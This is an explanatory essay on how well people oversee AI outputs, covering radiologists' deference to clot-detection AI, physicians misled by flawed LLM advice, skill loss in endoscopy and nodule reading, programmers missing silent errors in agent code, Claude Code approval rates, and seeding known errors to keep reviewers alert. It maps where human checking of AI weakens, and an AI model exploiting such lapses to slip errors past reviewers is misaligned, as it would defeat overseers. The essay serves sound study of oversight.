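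Tiredness is an unlikely explanation. During day shifts, radiologists rejected 18.5% of the clots the AI flagged, compared with 15.4% at night, and the difference was not statistically significant. The effect also lasted for years, so it looks more like a change of opinion or habit.

Radiologists also varied widely around the average. After five years, some still rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. The most sceptical radiologists went from rejecting around 65% to 30% by the second year, then back up to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have deferred too much at first and later relied more on their own judgement. But a quarter of radiologists typically read only about seven scans. The AI flags one scan in ten, so a single decision could move one of these radiologists from one end of the range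 to the other.

The researchers also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's highlighted image before signing. Those who did so for about 26% of alerts agreed with the AI most, at 91%. Agreement was only 81% among radiologists who rarely looked at the image, and the same among those who looked most often. The researchers suggest that those who rarely looked ignored the AI and relied on their own reading, while those who looked most often examined its evidence closely enough to find faults. If so, two radiologists can reject the same share of alerts even though only one of them is checking the AI's work.

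### Did the radiologists learn, or did they defer?

Radiologists may have rejected fewer alerts because they saw that patients with flagged scans usually did have clots and came to trust the alerts more, or because they stopped examining the alerts critically. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say their data fit both explanations, and add that hospitals may have encouraged agreement with the AI to reduce legal risk.

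Some invented figures show why the rejection rate can't settle the matter. Suppose that the AI flags 1,000 clots a year and is wrong about 100 of them:

| | False alarms rejected (of 100) | Real clots rejected (of 900) | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Second year, if radiologists learned when the AI is right | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Second year, if they deferred more in every case | 36 | 84 | 120 |

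The rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% in both cases. If the radiologists learned, they still catch 90% of the AI's false alarms, compared with 36% if they only deferred more. With deference, 64 patients a year are diagnosed with a clot they don't have and may be given drugs that can cause bleeding. Yet even deference reduces total mistakes in this example, from 220 to 148, because the radiologists had been rejecting so many real clots. Patients could therefore be better off overall even if the radiologists became worse at catching the AI's errors.

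Some of the findings are reassuring. Radiologists diagnosed clots in about 10% of scans both before and after the AI arrived, and death rates among patients hardly changed. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis also stayed at a little over three and a half hours. But that time includes waiting for the scan and for a radiologist to open it, so two minutes less spent on the images would barely change it.

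The steady 2 to 3% average matters most for a radiologist who worries about missed nodules. If radiologists had stopped reading the scans that the AI cleared, they would have stopped finding clots in them. However, the rate fell sharply for the typical radiologist, and a minority who disagreed with the AI more often kept the average up.

Follow-up scans partly show whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Some patients had a second scan within 30 days after the radiologist rejected a clot the AI had reported. On that scan, radiologist and AI agreed that 30.8% of these patients had a clot and that 65.4% did not. These percentages suggest that there were only about 26 such patients. They are also a poor sample because doctors order a second scan when they are still worried. In addition, a clot on the second scan may have formed after the first.

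Radiologists' diagnoses of clots that the AI did not detect are also open to doubt. When patients with such a diagnosis returned, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that there was no clot. Treatment may have dissolved some of the clots, but the radiologist may have been wrong about others, so the 2 to 3% doesn't measure how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

A hospital would need to know which alerts were false to tell whether its radiologists had learned from the AI or started deferring to it. It could ask a panel of specialists to reread a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's answer or the original diagnosis. Radiologists who had learned would reject fewer real clots over time but just as many false alarms, while those who had started deferring would reject fewer of both. The panel should also reread some of the scans that the AI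 cleared, since any clots the AI missed would be among them.

The hospital should compare the same radiologists over time, so that staff turnover doesn't distort the result. It should also line up the eight sites by the date each one started using the AI. If rejection fell at every site in its second year of using the AI, familiarity would be a better explanation than events in a particular calendar year. Records of how long radiologists spent on the images would show whether they were looking less. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered start dates to estimate the AI's effect on radiologists' skill.

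### When a language model gives the advice

Like the radiologist's AI, language models give their advice in fluent prose, and a doctor may have to work through the whole case again to check it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for three of the patients.

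About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning. Twenty hours of training did not prevent this. But Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the training may have reduced the harm without removing it.

Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Physicians may therefore defer to bad advice more because they are unsure and have an answer available than because the advice comes from a machine.

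A doctor can also recognise the right answer and still act on the wrong one. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiologists in training graded breast images and recommended what to do next after seeing deliberately wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they graded correctly, they still changed the recommendation to match the AI. Two of the radiologists in Kim's study gave a possible reason, which more knowledge of anatomy would not remove. They said they would feel compelled to follow up an aneurysm that the AI had flagged, even if they doubted it was there, because of the legal risk.

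Specialists did better in a trial of AMIE, Google's medical language model. General cardiologists who worked with it reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented details, in 6.5% of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that doctors overseeing the model usually identified them, and that doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. The cardiologists counted the hallucinations themselves, so the 6.5% would leave out any they missed. Errors were also common enough, at one response in 15, to keep reminding them to check.

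### Does the expertise itself last?

All the arguments for choosing expert overseers hold only if the overseers stay expert. But if an AI does most of the searching, a clinician gets less practice at finding things herself.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced an AI that points out possible growths during the examination. The researchers counted how often the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in examinations performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after.

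At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. They examined these patients without the AI, so they can't have been trusting its output. They may have lost skill, or grown used to waiting for a prompt and searched less actively.

The decline has other possible explanations. The centres did not choose at random who would be examined without AI, so the patients examined without it after its introduction may have been less likely to have adenomas. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who continued to work without AI over the same months. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, add that the study's design can't separate a loss of skill from a loss of effort. All 19 doctors were experienced, so the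 study shows that expertise may erode, but it didn't test whether beginners lose more.

Other gastroenterologists are less worried. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the results a reassuring signal that endoscopists who use such an AI keep learning. But doctors might learn from an AI while it shows them growths they would have missed, and still search less well when it is switched off.

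*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the radiologist's own work. It used 980 chest scans that three senior radiologists had read before their hospital introduced an AI for finding lung nodules. After using the AI for about 26 months, the radiologists stopped and reread their own scans without it. They reread them again after three more months without the AI.

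The radiologists had originally reported at least one nodule in 37.8% of the scans. The share was 26.5% on the first rereading and 43.2% on the second. Most of the change involved nodules of 5 millimetres or less. If the first rereading reflects a real decline in performance, the radiologists recovered within three months, which suggests that they had been searching less carefully rather than that they had forgotten what a nodule looks like.

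The radiologists' working conditions also changed. They wrote the original reports for real patients but did the rereadings for a study, using only the images, and people may search less hard when no patient depends on them. This difference can't explain the recovery, since both rereadings took place under the same conditions. But by the second rereading, the radiologists had seen the same scans only three months earlier and may have guessed what the study was about. They also reported more nodules than they had before ever using the AI, so something besides the return of an old skill probably contributed.

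Nobody established which nodules were real, so a radiologist who reports fewer tiny nodules might be missing them or making fewer false alarms. The study had three radiologists and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence that AI causes a lasting loss of skill, though it is a good reason to investigate further.

Gan and Gan explain how such a loss could become worse as AI improves, even if nobody is complacent. In their mathematical model, an organisation pays to keep its staff in practice. When the automated checker gets better, human skill adds less while the checker is working, so the organisation has less reason to pay for practice. In one example, staff and a mediocre checker together detect 86.8% of errors, and the staff still detect 75.0% when the checker first fails. With an excellent checker, they together detect 99.3%, but the organisation stops paying for practice, and its staff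 detect only 21.5% when the checker first fails.

The exact figures depend on what Gan and Gan assumed about costs and how fast skill fades. But a hospital that only measures how its radiologists perform with the AI would see the improvement from 86.8% to 99.3% and miss the decline in their unaided skill. To detect that decline, it would also have to test them from time to time on images the AI has not read.

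## Do skilled programmers and teachers catch errors in AI work?

Unlike a radiologist, a programmer can check an AI's work by running it. If the code crashes or fails a test, she knows at once that something is wrong. A teacher who reviews an AI's marking can often compare it with a list of correct answers. Overseeing an AI should therefore be easier in these jobs than in most. But some errors pass every test the overseer thinks to run, and people sometimes leave an error uncorrected even when they have all the information they need to spot it.

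### Silent errors in AI-written code

*Looks Fine to Me*, the laboratory study in which a visible failure briefly made people more alert, also compared programmers of different skill. Thirty-six participants each worked through six short Python tasks. In each task, an AI agent wrote one function, such as one to add up the charges on a member's account. Two of the six functions were correct. Two failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. The other two contained a silent error that passed the checks. In the billing task, the faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

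Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Even so, they fixed only 28 of 71 silent errors, or 39%. The rate rose with skill:

| Self-rated skill in Python | People | Silent errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced | 7 | 57.1% |

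People who often handed multi-step tasks to AI agents did not catch measurably more silent errors than people who rarely used agents this way. Few studies measure domain expertise and tool experience in the same people, and in this one only domain expertise was associated with better detection. With 36 participants, though, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of tool experience.

The advanced programmers' figure comes from seven people who faced two silent errors each and caught about eight of the 14. They still missed nearly half. Very experienced radiologists likewise resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners but still got many of those cases wrong.

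Most of the misses did not come from a failure to check. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent error:

| Stage reached | Silent errors (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked in some way beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors in other ways, one of them just by reading the code. In the earlier formula, these programmers had a high q and a low d. The largest group of misses came from people who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, and neither check was likely to expose the error. To expose the billing error, a programmer had to try a charge followed by an equal refund and see that the balance was not zero. Knowing which case to try is a large part of programming skill, so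 this is probably where expertise helped.

### How confident people were when they missed an error

Participants rated their confidence that each finished solution met the requirements. When they had missed a silent error, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases (79%). In the first round of three tasks, they were hardly more confident when they had fixed a silent error (4.30 on average) than when they had missed one (4.12).

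People's confidence did not match the difficulty of the error either. Only one of 12 people fixed an error that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking, yet average confidence on that task was 4.08. Less experienced programmers missed more errors but were not correspondingly less confident. So a company that asks reviewers to escalate only the work they feel unsure about would learn of few of the errors they miss.

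People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's usual ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent error and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants also spent nearly twice as long on tasks in which they fixed the error, 10.8 minutes against 5.8. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, and finding an error may itself make people feel they were thorough.

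### One correct task after a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a single correct task came in between.

If that difference is real, alertness faded much faster than the evidence justified. By Laplace's rule, counting only the tasks in one round, the chance that the next piece of code is wrong is two in three after one failure, and one in two after one failure and one success. A participant who had just seen both should still have checked very carefully.

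However, the sample is very small. The 11 tasks came from six people, and one more catch would have doubled their rate to 18%. The silent errors also varied in difficulty, with fix rates from 8% to 75%, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Overall, participants fixed roughly four in ten silent errors whether the visible failure came before or after them in the round. That comparison is hard to interpret because everyone had seen a visible failure by the second round. The researchers consider the evidence for rapid fading only suggestive.

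Another of their results suggests that some lessons last longer. After the first round, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent errors in that round and 51% in the next. They recognised more of the errors, though they did not check more often. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

The experiment suggests that skilled programmers start out more alert than beginners. It can't show whether their alertness declines more slowly, because no participant saw more than a few tasks in a row without an AI error.

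### Better judgement or more suspicion?

An expert might catch more of an AI's errors because she can tell good output from bad, or because she is more willing to reject AI output whether it is good or bad. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, collected data that can separate these explanations. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort rather than talent. Each participant judged 20 responses without help and 80 with advice from GPT-4, presented in four formats, with and without explanations. The advice was wrong in a fifth of those 80 cases.

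| Share of wrong judgements | Tutors | Non-tutors |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, participant saw its advice | 70% | 80% |
| Same kind of case, no advice | 52% | 54% |
| AI right, participant saw its advice | 18% | 11% |
| Same kind of case, no advice | 25% | 22% |

The figures with advice are averages over the four formats. Chen and colleagues' overall rates for following wrong advice, 66% and 74%, also include judgements people made without advice. Tutors resisted wrong advice more often than non-tutors, but they also rejected more correct advice. Because the AI was usually right, non-tutors were more accurate, at about 76% against 72% for tutors. Both groups would have been more accurate, at 80%, if they had accepted all the advice.

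A rough signal detection calculation from group averages suggests that the tutors' training did little to help them tell when the AI was wrong. The tutors rejected 30% of the wrong advice and 18% of the correct advice, while the non-tutors rejected 20% and 11%. Both groups had a sensitivity of about 0.4, meaning they were about equally able to tell wrong advice from correct advice. The tutors were more suspicious of the AI, with a criterion of roughly 0.7 compared with 1.0 for the non-tutors.

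These tutors may not have been experts in any useful sense. Their average age was 22, everyone took the same short course on praise before starting, and the tutors did no better than the others when working without the AI. The experiment is therefore better evidence about people who think of a task as their own than about people who know more. Unlike the tutors, the programmers who caught silent errors had a way to find out whether the AI's answer was right.

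Written explanations made participants more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People who review drafts in fluent prose may be swayed in the same way. Chen and colleagues also made the AI's first five suggestions in each format correct, to keep participants from losing confidence in it. Because every participant had the same opening run, as in Dratsch's mammography experiment, its effect is unknown.

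### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether professionals would correct an error that was easy to find. They showed 1,339 Greek schoolteachers, who had taught for 20 years on average, one piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, where the fair grade was 8 and the proposed grade was too harsh, while others saw work with one correct answer, where the fair grade was 2 and the proposed grade was too lenient. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI.

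When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were an average of 1.38 points from the fair grade when they thought a colleague had proposed it, and 1.58 points, or about 14% further, when they thought an AI had. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38 points. When the proposed grade was too lenient, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

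In *AI blind spot*, a Monash Business School article about the study, Megalokonomou suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. The teachers' ratings fit this explanation poorly. Teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI even when the grade was harsh, though by less than when the grade was lenient. They gave these ratings after choosing their own grade, so some may have been justifying that choice.

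The AI label clearly widened the gap among teachers with a master's degree or doctorate, by 0.44 points, but its effect on other teachers was small and uncertain. Younger teachers and those who felt confident with technology also deferred more to the harsh AI grade. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the ranges of uncertainty for some groups overlap. The effect did not vary significantly with years of teaching, which is arguably a better measure of grading expertise than a postgraduate degree.

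Even so, this is evidence that educated professionals don't always overrule a machine when they can see that it is wrong. The teachers could fix the grade by counting the correct answers, which takes no special knowledge, so the experiment gave expertise little chance to help.

The study also tested only the effect of a label. Each teacher saw one grade and knew nothing about the grader's earlier work, so a run without errors could not have influenced the result. In terms of Laplace's rule, the label may change a person's starting opinion, but the study does not show how quickly she relaxes afterwards.

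### Years with a flawed system

De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that most studies of reliance on AI last a single session. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2025), in *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI*, instead studied logistics experts who had used an AI planning system for several years. The experts came to trust it although they clearly saw its imperfections. According to de Jong, their trust seemed to depend on the system's performance, but also on its transparency and consistency and on their own values.

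Growing trust in a flawed system doesn't necessarily mean the experts became less alert. They may have learned which of its plans need checking, or they may have grown used to its known flaws and stopped looking for new ones. The study tracked the experts' opinions of the system, not how many of its errors they caught, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

### After fifty permission prompts

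Coding agents offer better data on long runs, because they record what their users approve. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default to approve each action before it took it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The command was only text in the prompt, so approving it did no harm.

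The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Even early in a session they rejected only about 17% of such commands, and after 50 or more prompts they rejected about 5%. This is one of the few measurements of how the catch rate changes over a long series of mostly routine approvals.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the decline. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click through from the start. They may also have been tired, and none of their own projects were at risk in the test environment. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the study to support replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. The published figures don't separate testers by skill, so they don't show whether expert programmers would have done better.

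In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before it starts work. They may do so more often because they disagree with the plan than because they found a mistake in it, but they are evidently still making decisions at that stage.

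### Less oversight, or a different kind?

People who have used Claude Code for longer approve fewer of its actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. These experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows one instruction), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed their method, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

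The conclusion is plausible, but the interruptions are weaker evidence for it than they look. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, they have more chances to interrupt each turn. If each turn had twice as many actions, interrupting 9% of turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than before. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. About a third supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions within months of signing up also probably differed from other users from the start.

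Agents also work unsupervised for longer when the user knows the subject well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude itself rated how well each user seemed to know the subject. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Sessions rated novice ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for those rated intermediate or higher.

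This does not show that experts catch more errors. Claude identified experts partly by whether they corrected it more than it corrected them, so the measure of expertise already includes some catching of errors. Verified success also depended on signs such as completed tests and the user's approval, so code with a silent error would count as a success if it passed its tests and satisfied its user.

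Whether fewer approvals mean less oversight depends on the kind of error. Someone who rejects only 5% of dangerous commands loses little protection when the approval prompts stop. If she watches the agent's progress instead, she may well catch more visible problems, such as a wrong approach or a repeated failure. But interrupting is too late once the agent has deleted a database, and she has no reason to interrupt when an error is silent. Unless she examines the finished work for silent errors, she is overseeing less than when she approved each step.

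### When there is twice as much to review

Reviewing finished work takes time that companies may not have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The company had reached that goal by April 2026. Proposed code changes had roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

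Over the study, the share of changes that a person other than the author reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Among the changes that people reviewed, the share with a comment therefore fell from about 44% to 31%. AI reviewers took up much of the work, and the share of changes they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

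The details suggest that reviewers were short of time, although the pattern looks like drift. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have given the same amount of close attention to a growing number of changes. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, people were no less likely to review those labelled as AI-written, and wrote slightly more comments on them. Late in the study, managers also decided to have some changes approved automatically, so those approvals were not lapses by reviewers.

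*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also gives a reason to doubt that programmers accept AI code without checking it. In open-source AI projects belonging to 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. However, the programmers in the open-source study by Yu and colleagues became more lenient towards AI code as they reviewed more of it, so practice may differ between projects.

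At He's company, output rose by similar proportions among junior and senior engineers, but the study did not test whether senior engineers reviewed more carefully under the extra load. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These figures are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they provide little evidence about errors that nobody has noticed, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem.

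## Do inserted known errors keep reviewers alert?

A company's records don't include the errors its reviewers miss. To estimate how many they miss, the company can insert known errors, called seeds, among the real items and count how often reviewers catch them. Seeds also give reviewers something to find, which might keep them alert when the AI makes almost no mistakes.

The British psychologist Donald Broadbent raised the idea in 1964 for radar and industrial inspection, where people watch for signals that rarely appear. Airports later built it into their X-ray machines under the name threat image projection, and their records are the best evidence of how it works over several years.

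### How airports project threats

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, describe the system. For cabin baggage, it works like this:

1. The machine picks a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb and merges it into the scan of a passenger's bag at a random position.
2. The screener has a limited time to decide whether the bag contains a threat. She doesn't know that this one is fictional.
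3. A message tells her that she found a projected threat or missed one. If she raises an alarm when the machine has projected nothing, a message tells her that too.
4. She examines the bag again without the projected image, because it may also contain a real threat.
5. The machine adds the hit or miss to her personal record.

According to Buser, airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. For hold baggage, the machine can show a stored image of a whole bag, because the screener often can't see the passengers or their luggage. The airport can also show stored images of harmless bags and count false alarms on them. It can't count false alarms properly for cabin baggage, because an alarm on a bag with no projected image might mean the screener has found a real knife.

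The system measures how many threats screeners catch, shows them threats more often, and tells them about their mistakes. It could do any one of these well and the others badly.

### How well do the scores measure a reviewer?

A score is useful for judging individuals only if the same person gets a similar score when tested again. Hofer and Schwaninger checked this with 333 cabin baggage screeners by comparing each person's catch rate on even-numbered days with their rate on odd-numbered days. Even with seven months of data, the correlation was only 0.33. For 74 hold baggage screeners, it was 0.70 with one month of data and above 0.9 with six.

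The difference probably came from the images. Cabin screeners caught nearly all of the projected threats, so good and poor screeners got similar scores. The hold system used harder images and always showed a given bomb in the same position in the same bag. In cabin baggage, a screener might see a gun in an almost empty bag one day and under a tangle of cables the next, so luck affected her score more.

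Buser later analysed four years of data from another airport, with 728 cabin screeners and about 1.2 million projected threats. Around 100 threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is good enough for a rough comparison. If a poor score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, she recommends at least 0.8. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted her data well, shows how many more threats that takes:

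increase in number of threats = [0.8 × (1 − 0.7)] / [0.7 × (1 − 0.8)] ≈ 1.7

An airport would therefore need about 170 threats per screener before it could fairly act on the result.

Buser also compared the scores with 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners with higher scores were more likely to catch these items. But screeners overall caught only 79.5% of them, a smaller share than they caught of the projected threats. An airport that assumed its screeners caught real items as often as projected ones would therefore overestimate its security.

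The scores became less informative over time. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 took 92 threats per screener in the first half-year and 205 in the eighth. The average catch rate had risen, perhaps because screeners had learned the images. A score can therefore rise while attention declines, if people learn to recognise old seeds faster than they lose interest in new ones.

### Do extra errors help people find the real ones?

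The Carnegie Mellon surveillance experiment is often cited as evidence that simulated threats keep guards alert. In it, 108 people watched building interiors on a four-way split screen for two hours. Their main task was to count and sort the hats that people wore, but they also had to summon the police with a mouse click if they saw a threat. According to FMLink's *Training with repeated rare events could improve security screening* (2013), the participants were in three groups of 36, which saw two, nine or 25 threats. The group that saw 25 missed a much smaller share of them than the group that saw two. Most of the missed threats were blatant, such as someone brandishing a knife.

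Judith Gelernter, who ran the study, concluded that simulated threats would make guards more likely to notice real ones. Her experiment didn't test this directly, because the miss rates covered all the threats each group saw, not a common set of "real" threats shown to everyone. People who saw 25 threats also had more practice. They may have called the police more readily about everything, but FMLink doesn't give the false-alarm rates needed to check this.

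In a 2007 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, described in Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage. A target appeared in 2% of the images, and people received no feedback on their answers. Among these images, the researchers placed ten separate bursts of 40 images in which half contained a target, and they gave feedback during the bursts. People's miss rate was then no higher for rare targets than for frequent ones, but they raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity stayed about the same.

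Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* counts only the bursts as a success. Chen and Howe describe another partial success, in which people searching for tools found a rare tool more often if another kind of tool appeared frequently. But a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. By the same reasoning, planting wrong measurements in a radiologist's drafts might not help her notice a nodule missing from the draft.

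The bursts also added a very large number of targets, with 400 extra images containing 200 targets to help people find 20 rare ones. A hospital could not realistically ask a radiologist to review 400 extra drafts for every 1,000 real ones, and it is uncertain whether a few inserted errors would have the same effect.

We also can't tell from the experiment whether the frequent targets or the feedback caused the effect, since the bursts provided both. The argument for feedback is good, because reviewers otherwise seldom learn what they have missed. In *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) tried a substitute that marked the parts of an image a person had already looked at, but it did not help.

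### Better detection or more alarms?

If people catch more errors only because they flag more work, they will also reject more good work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on what changes when targets become rare. People became much less willing to report a target, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. The true shift in willingness may be smaller, because the smallest studies found the largest effects, which suggests that some studies with weaker results were never published.

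If rarity mainly makes people reluctant to raise an alarm, making errors more frequent should mainly remove that reluctance. In some kinds of work, it may also improve sensitivity. Chen and Howe mention studies in which bursts of frequent targets improved the sensitivity of cervical cancer screeners and newly trained airport screeners. The breast specialists in Evans and colleagues' study also seemed to search less thoroughly in the clinic, where cancers were rare, so they might have lost some sensitivity that more frequent targets could restore.

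Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their willingness shifted, which is a reason to doubt that expertise makes inserted errors unnecessary. The two groups may still react differently, since the professional observers in Lyu and colleagues' blood-cell experiment changed less than novices.

Their analysis also found that the shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. If targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn not to expect anything. An employer should therefore tell reviewers about the inserted errors they miss, but also confirming every correct approval may do harm.

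We can't assume that a 2% seeding rate has a large effect. In Caruso and colleagues' data, the shift in people's willingness to report a target grew by about 0.054 standard deviations for each percentage point of difference in how common targets were. At that rate, raising the error rate from 0.1% to 2.1% would change a reviewer's willingness to report an error by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. But the conditions they compared differed by at least 25 points, and few of the studies went below 1%. The effect could be larger near zero, where people may respond to a 21-fold increase rather than to a difference of two points.

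Chen and Howe tested a much heavier scheme for breast screening, using simulated images. They compared the standard arrangement, in which two people looked at each image, with one in which a single person looked at each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about them, because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists, and received feedback only on those images. When the targets were blurred discs resembling tumours, the extra images probably raised the catch rate, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Participants did not get better at telling images with a target from those without, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

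This was a hard test because the seeds had to make up for the loss of a second reader. Most participants were students without medical training. In the seeded arrangement, two reviewers in turn could confirm a suspicious image, while in the standard one a single reviewer settled disagreements. That difference alone could have raised both the catch rate and the number of false alarms.

If seeds only make the radiologist more willing to flag errors, she will also raise more false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that one AI draft in 1,000 is wrong, and seeds raise her catch rate from 60% to 80% while her sensitivity stays at 2.3. Her false-alarm rate then rises from about 2% to about 7%. Over 5,000 drafts, she catches one more real error and raises about 260 more false alarms.

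Accepting more false alarms to catch more errors can still be worthwhile if a missed error would have very serious consequences. In Gan and Gan's example of an excellent checker that has just failed, the staff would detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5% if they accepted a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%.

### Showing people failures in training

Employers can also expose people to known errors before they start the job. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this with 24 people who supervised a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. The researchers recorded how much information each person looked at before accepting the aid's diagnosis. People who had experienced some of the aid's rare failures during training checked significantly more than those who had not, but the training did not eliminate complacency. Those who followed the aid's wrong advice tended to have checked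 the least.

The experiment measured checking directly, so its result reflects more than a readiness to raise the alarm. The result is consistent with the later Berlin study by Manzey and colleagues, in which an early failure kept students' checking high for the rest of the session. Neither experiment followed people over months of work.

Other evidence suggests that the effect of a single reminder doesn't last long. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets fades over a few dozen images, and the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* may have become less alert after one correct task. Training with failures is cheap and seems worth doing, but an employer that wants a lasting effect will probably have to keep repeating it.

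### A seeding scheme for AI drafts

Suppose the radiologist reads 100 drafts a day and one draft in 1,000 is wrong. She will encounter a real error about once every two working weeks. If the hospital plants an error in two of every 100 drafts, errors become about 21 times as frequent, and she encounters about two a day. The average gap between errors falls from 1,000 drafts to about 48, which is close to the few dozen images over which the effect of a burst wears off.

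The hospital should choose which drafts to seed at random, so that each has a 2% chance of containing a seed. If every hundred drafts contained exactly two seeds, she could relax as soon as she had found both. She should also learn afterwards which errors were seeds. Otherwise, she will overestimate how often the AI makes mistakes, because about 20 of every 21 errors she meets will be seeds.

Two weeks of work would give the hospital about 20 seeds. If she catches 16 of them, her measured catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. She could be an excellent reviewer or a mediocre one. To find out whether her catch rate has fallen, the hospital needs many more:

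| Fall in catch rate | Seeds needed in each period | Working days in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | about 80 | 40 |
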